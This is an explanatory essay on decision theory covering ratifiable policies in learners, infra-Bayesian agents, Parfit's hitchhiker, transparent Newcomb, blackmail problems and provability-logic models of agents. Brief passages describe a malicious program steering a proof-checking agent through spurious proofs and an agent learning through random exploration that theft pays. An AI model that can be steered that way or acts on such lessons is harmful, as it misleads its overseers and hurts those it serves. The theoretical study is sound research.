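If rewards depend continuously on the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues consider Death in Damascus with free travel, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common kind of learner nearly always chooses the act with the highest estimated value and explores the others with a small probability that shrinks over time. It never gives the two cities equal probabilities, so it can't settle on any policy in this problem.

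Another common kind of learner, the softmax learner, gives each act a probability that rises smoothly with the act's estimated value, and favours the highest-valued acts more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus where going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the learner reliably found this policy if the shift towards the highest-valued acts was slow enough.

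But they also construct a problem with three acts in which the softmax learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy gives each act a probability of one third. When the learner gets close to this policy, the rewards push it away.

Learners might also fail to settle in less artificial problems. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities. The learner got 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Both kinds of learner kept changing their policies. The one that mostly chose the best-looking act went through longer and longer cycles, so even the proportion of rounds in which it had played rock did not seem to settle. Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues for ever.

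### Infra-Bayesian agents

The value-based learner goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it assigns values to acts. An agent could instead assign values to policies, as in infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020. Infra-Bayesianism also changes how an agent handles uncertainty.

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability, and values a policy by its average result. It can go badly wrong if none of its hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can also have uncertainty that it has no grounds to express as probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It then considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy whose worst result across those hypotheses is best.

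Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first learning agent of this kind for simple problems that don't involve a sequence of states. Each hypothesis in the agent's set consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the reward for each history, the hypothesis values it at

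λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The agent takes the lowest of these values across the set. After an observation, a Bayesian agent discards the histories that the observation rules out, but this agent adds to the offset what it would have expected to earn in them. For example, if a fair coin lands heads and the agent's plan would have earned 6 on tails, the offset rises by 3. The agent then rescales its hypotheses. This procedure is meant to keep its later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start. With only one hypothesis in the set, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, and in a test on four simple gambling problems the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

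For Newcomb's problem, the researchers put $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy's expected value is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Increasing p is worthwhile if 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, which means the accuracy α must be above 0.55. In averages over 1,000 rounds at each accuracy, the agent took one box above this threshold and two below it.

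EDT gives the same threshold for these payoffs. Unlike in Death in Damascus, the value is linear in p, so the agent never needs to randomise. The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Its success in this experiment comes from evaluating policies, which a Bayesian agent could also do. The researchers say the same approach also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

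The other experiments test the response to uncertainty. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a reward may change every round, and an opponent may control it, but it stays between 30% and 70% for the first lever and between 40% and 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents used for comparison are each certain of one extreme case, and some choose the first lever. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed chances equally likely would also choose the second.

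In the last experiment, one lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better lever also sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior probability for the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with one that was sometimes badly wrong. The results below are for agents that always chose the lever with the best estimate. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent got than it would have got by following the best policy for the world it was in.

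| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore did much better than a Bayesian agent that was wrongly confident of being safe, but no better than one with accurate beliefs. When nearly every world was safe, its caution led to about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret.

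## Outcomes that depend on what the agent would do in other situations

In Death in Damascus, a randomised policy could change the man's prospects through an act he never ended up doing. A deterministic policy can do the same if somebody responds to what the agent would do in a situation that may not arise. For example, the shopkeeper who would refuse to pay blackmail benefits if potential blackmailers expect the refusal and so never threaten him.

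### Paying for a lift after the ride

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined that his car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers a large reward for a lift home. He can't pay until he gets there, and he can't lie convincingly. If he cares only about himself, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. He knows this, so he can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves without him.

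In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, dying in the desert is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city in return for the lift. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal agent that reaches the city doesn't pay, because it has nothing to gain by then. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is safe, and paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so the driver almost always leaves them there. A functional agent would pay, so the driver almost always gives it the lift.

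The driver doesn't need to be nearly so perceptive. The forum wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces would be enough. If she judges correctly with probability R, the expected loss is $1,000 × R + $1,000,000 × (1 − R) for an agent that would pay and $1,000,000 × R for one that wouldn't. It is therefore better to be an agent that would pay whenever R is above about 0.50025.

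### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box upon seeing both full. Otherwise she left it empty.

The agent can see a full second box or an empty one, and can take one box or two in each case, so there are four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they have these payoffs:

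| Policy | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, two if empty | full: $1,000,000 | empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box either way | full: $1,000,000 | empty: $0 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes either way | empty: $1,000 | full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Two boxes if full, one if empty | empty: $0 | full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

An agent that would take one box on seeing a full one can therefore expect about $990,000, and an agent that would take both can expect about $11,000. But for an agent that is already looking at a full box, only one column is left:

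| | Second box is full |
|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes now yields $1,000 more, and CDT and EDT both recommend it. In the standard problem, EDT recommends taking one box because the act is evidence about what the closed box contains. Here the agent can see the contents, so its act provides no further evidence about them.

FDT still recommends taking one box. A functional agent that sees a full box considers what its decision function should return for the input "full box". If the function returned "two boxes" for that input, the predictor would probably have forecast this and left the box empty. The agent therefore uses its observation to identify which output it is choosing, but still includes the other scenarios in its calculation. MacDermott and colleagues include the problem to show that decision theories also have to settle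 how an agent should use its observations.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that FDT does better here than in the standard problem because it has more information. When the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty, which happens 1% of the time, the agent can see this and take the $1,000, which raises its expected payoff by $10.

### Why the two problems are equivalent

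Yudkowsky and Soares argue that taking one transparent box is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. In both problems, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs makes the two sets of payoffs identical, and this doesn't change the choice because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

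| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Payoff + $1,001,000 | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city, doesn't pay | $0 | $1,001,000 | Full, takes both |
| Reaches the city, pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | Full, takes one |
| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Empty, takes both |

The hitchhiker's problem lacks only the outcome in which the agent finds the second box empty and still leaves the $1,000, which no agent that wants money would choose.

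Many people nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these judgments differ because of how the problems are worded, and they put little trust in intuitions that change with the description. One story emphasizes death in the desert and the other emphasizes money left in a box, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life.

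The betrayal may be a real difference between the two problems, though. A hitchhiker who would be ashamed to cheat the driver has a different outcome in the top row, much like the agent who was ashamed of greed in the standard problem, and even CDT could then recommend paying. The equivalence holds for agents that care only about the money and their survival. For them, the two problems should have the same answer, but someone who is sure that the agent should take both boxes could just as well conclude that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay.

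### Can the whole problem go into one table?

Savage advised treating a chain of decisions as a single choice between plans. For the walker with the umbrella, it made no difference whether the choice came before the forecast or after it. If x is an observation and π(x) is the act that policy π gives for it, the value of the policy is

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · EU(π(x) | x).

If P(x) is the same for every policy, the agent can maximise each term separately, so the best policy consists of the best act after each observation.

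In the transparent problem, P(x) depends on the policy. Switching from one box to two on seeing a full box adds $1,000 to the payoff whenever the box is full, but it cuts the probability of a full box from 99% to 1%. The best policy therefore includes taking only one box on seeing a full box, even though that act looks worse once the agent has made the observation.

Some decision theorists think the table of policies contains everything that matters. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that an agent that chooses between policies can always pick the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, whereas an agent that waits for the observation before choosing can't always carry out the best policy. The first agent's expected payoff at the start is therefore never lower than the second's.

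The opposing view is that the normal form leaves out when the agent acts and what it knows by then. Consider an ordinary blackmailer who can't call off a threat once she has made it. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first:

| | She makes the threat | She does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | −$1,000, $1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Refuse if threatened | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 | $0, $0 |

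This table has one equilibrium in which she makes the threat and the agent pays, and another in which the agent would refuse and she does nothing. Working backwards from the last move rules out the second, because an agent that has received the threat does better by paying. This argument relies on the order of moves, which the table does not show.

A defender of the normal form can reply that the table still reflects the difference, because paying is at least as good as refusing in both columns and better in one. But this dominance argument assumes that the column doesn't depend on the row. If the blackmailer can predict the agent's policy, the agent will usually end up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the bottom right is better.

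So the reduction preserves the value of each policy at the start, provided that the payoffs include the way observations depend on the policy and any effect of the plan itself, as in the trust game where Ann's plan affected her disappointment. It doesn't preserve the position of an agent that has already seen the full box. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should judge its act from that position, and the omission is a loss only if it should.

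### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a sharper version of the blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Running the program also sends the agent a letter, and she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

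A causal or evidential agent that gets the letter pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she runs the program. A functional agent would refuse, so it never gets a letter if the blackmailer's predictions are perfect.

Now suppose that she is always right about agents that would pay, but when an agent would refuse, she wrongly predicts payment with probability ε.

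| Policy | Chance of a letter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | ε | $1,000,000 × ε |

The two policies are equally good when ε is 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing has an expected loss of $900 and a functional agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost it $1,000,000.

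They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This doesn't fit their calculation, because the expected loss from refusing would be only $110. The figure is probably a slip for 0.11%, which gives an expected loss of $1,100 and makes paying better.

They also deny that the agent is ignoring the letter. Without the letter, the agent would have been choosing its function's output for a different input. But it does not treat the letter as proof that it must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, because it supposes that a different output could have led to a different observation.

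### Being paid for an intention

In these problems, the prediction is about an act, but in the toxin puzzle, which Spohn used to defend taking one box, the reward is for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not the person drinks it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes the original version, in which the toxin causes a day of illness and the reward is $1,000,000, which would be in the bank hours before the time for drinking.

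| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to | a day's illness | nothing |

The top right cell is the best outcome, but nobody can reach it by planning to. Someone who plans to change their mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. The contract also forbids hypnosis and creating a separate reason to drink, such as hiring a hitman to punish a change of mind. There is no evidence that people who drink are more likely to have won, because in Kavka's story either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers.

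Kavka explains the difficulty by arguing that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than commands that people can give themselves at will. The million dollars gives the person a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but the person has no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Kavka compares this to belief, since people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them.

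The puzzle shows that the hitchhiker's problem is ambiguous. A driver who detects lies can tell whether the promise is sincere when it is made, but a hitchhiker could sincerely intend to pay, change their mind in the city, and so get the lift and keep the $1,000. The problem matches the transparent boxes only if the driver predicts the payment itself or the hitchhiker's intentions reliably lead to acts. Yudkowsky and Soares assume reliable intentions when they suppose that their agents know what they would do on arrival.

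The same distinction matters for the toxin. If the scanner's reading depends on what the person's decision function will return tomorrow, the puzzle has the structure of the hitchhiker's problem, and FDT recommends drinking. If it detects only a state of mind at midnight, and tomorrow's decision could go either way whatever that state was, drinking gains nothing under any of the three theories. (Whether a reward for a state of mind is a fair test of a decision theory is a separate question.)

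### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves to take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem if they had enough warning. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had. An agent that does this doesn't need to spend resources on binding itself or to see the problem coming.

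The step from binding to acting is open to an objection that Parfit made against David Gauthier, a philosopher whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is rational to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One makes threats with a bomb to enslave the other, who escapes by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to die for a coconut, however useful the disposition has been.

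In another of Parfit's cases, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber sees no point in threatening him. While insane, he burns his own manuscripts. Gauthier's principle seems to imply that burning them is rational, because the insanity is useful. FDT doesn't imply this if, as Parfit stipulates, the robber is responding to the drug and not to what the man will do to his manuscripts. But the coconut case is close to blackmail by someone who occasionally makes mistakes. If the mistakes are rare enough, FDT seems to recommend refusing, so Parfit's objection applies to FDT too.

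Timing also creates a difficulty, because binding itself helps a causal agent only if doing so can still affect the prediction. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that uses the agent's DNA, and point out that what the agent would have bound itself to depends on how early it imagines making the choice. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher has a copy of a share-trading program's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it never pays.

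A causal agent turns this down, because the researcher's forecast is based on the old code and rewriting the program now can't change it. The agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since refusing to pay after the virus is out would cost it $50 million more than paying. So a causal agent would not always bind itself to do what FDT recommends. The argument from precommitment works best when the warning comes before the predictor has examined the agent. In other cases, it relies on FDT's view of what depends on the choice.

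### The argument from the value of information

Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an evidential agent violates this principle in the transparent problem, because it would pay for a blindfold. If the agent couldn't see the second box, it would face the standard problem, take one box and expect $990,000. If it could see the box, it would take both and expect $11,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, provided that the predictor knows about the blindfold and forecasts the choice the agent will make while wearing it.

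This argument has less force against CDT, since a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it can see what they contain. It also isn't clear that the information itself harms the evidential agent. Looking at the box can't reduce what is inside, because the predictor has already filled or emptied it. The agent does worse because the predictor responds to how the agent would use the information. The usual economic principle concerns cases where nobody responds in this way.

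An agent that chooses between policies is better protected against losing by looking at information. It can always choose a policy that ignores the information, so looking can't lower its expected payoff unless someone responds to the looking itself. This advantage is again in expected payoff calculated before the agent has looked.

### Judging the choice in the situation the agent is in

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, makes the most direct objection to this way of counting in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed,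 but Schwarz objects that this victim already has been, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

He adds that if the blackmailer were perfect, FDT would evaluate refusing by considering only scenarios where the agent never gets the chance to refuse. He therefore thinks FDT's defenders should describe these scenarios as what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if the agent refused.

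A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. By the calculation for mechanical blackmail, a functional agent for whom ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 refuses to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz answered that FDT still recommends ruin over losing a dollar in some possible cases.

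The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Suppose a million agents would refuse mechanical blackmail and the error rate is 0.09%. About 900 of them get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. A million agents that would pay lose $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion, so refusing is the better policy on average. But among agents that have a letter, those that pay lose $999,000 less than those that refuse. Likewise, whatever is in the second transparent box, an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one that takes only the second.

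Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent inclined to take both boxes will find the second one empty 99 times out of 100. An agent's inclination mainly affects how likely it is to see a full box, so comparing only agents that already see one leaves out that effect. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main reason to favour a decision theory is that it gets more utility, and they would want someone they loved to follow FDT.

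Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents often do better on average with FDT. He thinks this answers an engineer's question about what sort of agent to build, not the question facing an agent that already has the letter. He prefers to test the theories by comparing their results across many decision problems, regardless of how each problem came about. He admits he can't prove this is the right test.

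Another reply is that the agent might not be the real victim. Soares and Fallenstein write that an agent choosing a policy acts, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the threat or is part of the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz responds to a similar suggestion by saying he is sure he is the real version of himself. He could be wrong if the blackmailer's prediction involves a conscious simulation, and Neal's argument would then give even a causal agent a reason to refuse. If the blackmailer just knows the victim well, the victim seems to have less reason to doubt that the letter is real.

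Schwarz also suggests changing what an agent cares about so that it resists blackmail. A causal agent that is too proud to give in will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. The commenter objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for achieving them. Pride also doesn't help with the transparent boxes, where Schwarz's agent would still take both, although he thinks such situations practically never arise.

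## Decision problems written as programs that call the agent

Settling the arguments about hitchhikers and blackmailers requires knowing what depends on the agent's choice, and functional decision theory has no general method for determining this. One way to make the question more precise is to write the whole decision problem as a computer program that contains the agent. The code then specifies exactly how the predictor works, but it doesn't directly specify what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent needs some mathematical logic to work that out.

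### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program U, the universe, which calls another program A, the agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.) A returns 1 to take one box or 2 to take both, and U returns the payoff. In outline, U does this:

```
forecast = output of A
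closed box = 1,000,000 if forecast is 1, otherwise 0
act = output of A
payoff = closed box if act is 1, otherwise closed box + 1,000
```

A has no input and uses no randomness, so both calls return the same number. U can therefore return only 1,000,000 or 1,000. The usual payoff table has two more cells, in which the predictor is wrong, but no agent can reach them here.

*Controlling Constant Programs* points out that this set-up is an odd control problem because U has no settings. In an ordinary control problem, the result is a function of some settings, and the task is to find the best ones. Here, once somebody has written U and A, what U returns is a fact of arithmetic, and the agent controls it only in the sense that A's calculation is part of U's.

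The obvious way for A to choose would be to run U and look at the payoff. But U calls A, which would run U again, which would call A again, and so on for ever. A therefore has to reason about U without running it. It has the source code of both programs (a technique called quining lets a program refer to its own code), and it looks for proofs of statements such as

if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000.

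This follows from U's code alone. If A returns 1, the first call fills the closed box and the second call collects its contents. A similar proof shows that U returns 1,000 if A returns 2. In an earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev described an agent that searches for such proofs up to a maximum length. If it finds these two proofs and no others, it can compare the payoffs and take one box.

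### The five-and-ten problem

The search can also find proofs of conditionals whose "if" part is false. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if A returns 1, it is true that U returns 0 if A returns 2, and also, in Slepnev's example, that Santa Claus appears if A returns 2. A formal system can prove such statements because it can verify what a program returns by working through its steps.

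Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can mislead an agent in a very easy problem. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U returns the value of the bill. The agent follows three steps:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
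3. Otherwise, take the $10.

No such proof ought to exist, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P itself. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

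1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this by examining the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

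The proof is valid and P is true, but P is useless as a guide to action. The second half of P is true only because the agent leaves the $10 behind. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein first noticed the problem. The post describes an agent that accepts proofs from another program and takes whichever action a valid proof shows to be best. A malicious program can control the agent by giving it a spurious proof, even though the agent checks every line.

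The agent's steps treat the two bills differently because $10 is the default. An agent that accepts any proof about the two payoffs and tries short proofs first would take the $10, because U is so simple that the correct proof is short. But in a more complicated universe with the same payoffs, the correct proof is longer while the spurious one is about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

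Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning can still work within that 95%. Making the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, helps more because the agent learns what each act leads to. But an act done at random can have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that the agent commits only as a random experiment, so the agent may learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though it wouldn't get the job if stealing were its policy.

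People take the $10 without difficulty. They might think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but such odd thoughts don't change their choice. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people do something here that nobody yet understands.

### Making the agent's act unprovable

Slepnev's 2011 agent avoids spurious proofs by what he calls playing chicken with the universe. It has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The oracle can also tell whether a statement is provable, because a search for a proof stops only if there is one. The agent uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers (which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers). It follows three rules:

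1. If S proves that the agent won't do some act, do that act.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each act that S proves would follow from it. If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

Because of the first rule, a sound system (one that proves only true statements) can never prove that the agent won't do a particular act. If it did, the agent would do that act and make the theorem false.

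This also rules out spurious payoffs. Suppose S proved that U returns 42 if A returns 1. S also proves that U returns 1,000,000 if A returns 1. U can't return both, so S could prove that A doesn't return 1, which a sound system can't do. Only the correct payoffs remain, so the agent takes one box.

The rule is hard to avoid for agents that learn about their universe only from proofs of this kind, though it may look like a trick. If an agent has no such rule for some act, Löb's theorem can yield a proof that it won't do that act, even in a simple universe where the act has the highest payoff. A larger drawback is that the agent needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has. The agent also gives up if some act has no provable payoff, and Slepnev notes in the comments on the post that this often happens in games between players in asymmetrical positions.

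### Provability logic

Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, put problems of this kind into a simpler language called provability logic, which *A primer on provability logic* explains. It adds one symbol, □, to ordinary logic. □P means that Peano arithmetic proves P. ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove ¬□⊥.

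A formula is a theorem of provability logic exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. A computer can always decide whether a formula is a theorem, although this may take a very long time.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* translates a small decision problem into this language. The payoff is 10 if the agent does the first of two acts and 5 if it does the second. The agent does the first act if it can prove that this pays 10, and otherwise does the second. Let A mean "the agent does the first act" and U mean "the payoff is 10". Then

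U ↔ A

A ↔ □(A → U)

where ↔ means "if and only if". Replacing U with A in the second line gives A ↔ □(A → A). The statement A → A is trivially provable, so A is true, and the agent does the first act and gets 10. Nobody had to run either program to find this out.

A appears without a box in the first line because the universe can run the agent, but U appears inside a box in the second line because the agent can only reason about the universe.

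The box also ensures that such equations have a solution. Without it, a sentence that refers to itself can have no consistent truth value or too many:

| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬p | none, because p would be true if it were false |
| p ↔ p | every sentence |
| p ↔ □p | only provable sentences, by Löb's theorem |
| p ↔ ¬□p | only sentences equivalent to ¬□⊥ |

According to the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, if every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, the equation has a solution that doesn't contain p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The theorem extends to several equations at once, and a computer can calculate the solutions.

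### A problem and a theory as programs with slots

Fallenstein used this theorem to define decision problems and decision theories. An agent is a list of sentences, one for each act, of which provably exactly one is true. The true sentence identifies what the agent does. A universe is a similar list with one sentence for each outcome, ranked from best to worst. Then:

- A decision problem, P, is a universe with a slot for an agent.
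- A decision theory, T, is an agent with a slot for a universe. T can mention the universe only inside boxes.

If an agent a follows theory T in problem P, its act and the resulting outcome u have to satisfy

a ↔ T(u) and u ↔ P(a).

Combining these gives a ↔ T(P(a)). Every a on the right is inside a box, because T puts its whole universe inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem therefore gives exactly one solution, so every theory determines exactly one act and one outcome in each problem.

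Among games whose payoffs depend on beliefs, the bravery game has three equilibria, and a surprise proposal game with a jump in its payoffs has none. Fallenstein's agents, by contrast, always have a definite act, because they respond to what is provable about the outcome and not to the outcome itself.

The definitions assume that somebody has already separated the agent from its universe. Demski and Garrabrant remark that making a hole for the agent is most of the work. Slepnev's U calls the agent twice, so the same program determines both the forecast and the choice. A causal decision theorist facing the boxes would want to change only the second call. The notation can also give each call its own slot, but putting one agent in both slots already treats the forecast as depending on the choice, as FDT does.

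### Extensional problems

A problem is extensional if any two agents that do the same act get the same outcome, whatever their algorithms. This makes exact the informal idea of a fair problem, in which the agent's reward depends on its behaviour and not on how it decides. In symbols,

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a ↔ b means that agents a and b do the same act. If this formula is a theorem of provability logic, the problem is provably extensional.

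Every problem that only runs the agent, and so never mentions it inside a provability operator (□), is provably extensional. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is one example. It is equivalent to a one-column table in which taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking two pays $1,000.

Problems whose outcomes depend on what is provable about the agent can fail the test. Suppose the outcome is good if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does act 1. One agent always does act 1, and another does act 1 unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, both agents do act 1, but it can prove this only of the first, because proving it of the second would mean proving ¬□⊥, the consistency of Peano arithmetic. The agents therefore get different outcomes even though they act the same way.

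### Evil problems

A forum user called drnickbone argued that no decision theory can get the best available outcome in every extensional problem, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a proof.

Take any theory T, and let b be the act that T does in the problem described here. An agent that does b gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best. With two acts and two outcomes, the problem is

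- best outcome: ¬(a ↔ b)
- second-best outcome: a ↔ b.

The definition looks circular, since b is what T does in a problem that mentions b. But T mentions its universe only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that b exists and is unique. Since b is then a fixed act, the problem is just one of two simple tables:

| What T does | Payoff for act 1 | Payoff for act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | second-best | best |
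| Act 2 | best | second-best |

An agent that follows T always gets the second-best outcome. The problem is still provably extensional, because it only runs the agent and compares its act with b. An agent that does b for different reasons gets the same outcome as one that follows T, and a program that just returns the other act gets the best outcome. Every theory has an "evil" problem of this kind, so no theory is optimal in all extensional problems.

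Suppose T does whatever act it can prove to have the best outcome, and its formal system is sound. If T could prove that act 2 has the best outcome, it would do act 2. Act 2 would then have the second-best outcome, and the theorem would be false. So T can't prove which act is better, even though the problem is only a table with two entries.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano replied that such examples rely on a computational trick. In the version he discusses, an agent that uses CDT beats one that uses UDT because it first works out what the UDT agent does and then does something else. This requires it to think for strictly longer, so its win is no more surprising than that of an agent with eleven years to think over one with ten. The UDT agent can do equally well if it is told what the CDT agent decides. Christiano concludes that the CDT agent wins because it knows something the other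 doesn't, not because it is wiser. A program that always returns act 2 does no thinking and still wins whenever T does act 1, but this is luck unless its programmer has worked out what T does.

Christiano also asked whether evil problems need a discontinuous dependence on the theory's decision, with payoffs that swap abruptly when the decision changes. A randomised version suggests that this dependence matters. Suppose T does each of two acts with probability ½, and the problem sets b by a separate draw with the same odds. Every agent then has a 50% chance of matching b, so no agent does better than T. This works only if the outcome of T's own draw can't be predicted in the problem. Fallenstein's agents don't randomise, so they can't use this defence.

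### An optimality theorem

Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result about a version of UDT that Slepnev had formulated in provability logic. Its agent starts with the best outcome and checks each act in turn for a proof that doing it leads to that outcome. If it finds one, it does that act. Otherwise, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it does a default act.

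This order of search avoids the error in the five-and-ten problem. The agent first looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays $10. No such proof can exist, because the agent would act on it and get only $5, which would make the theorem false. The agent then finds the proof that taking the $10 pays $10.

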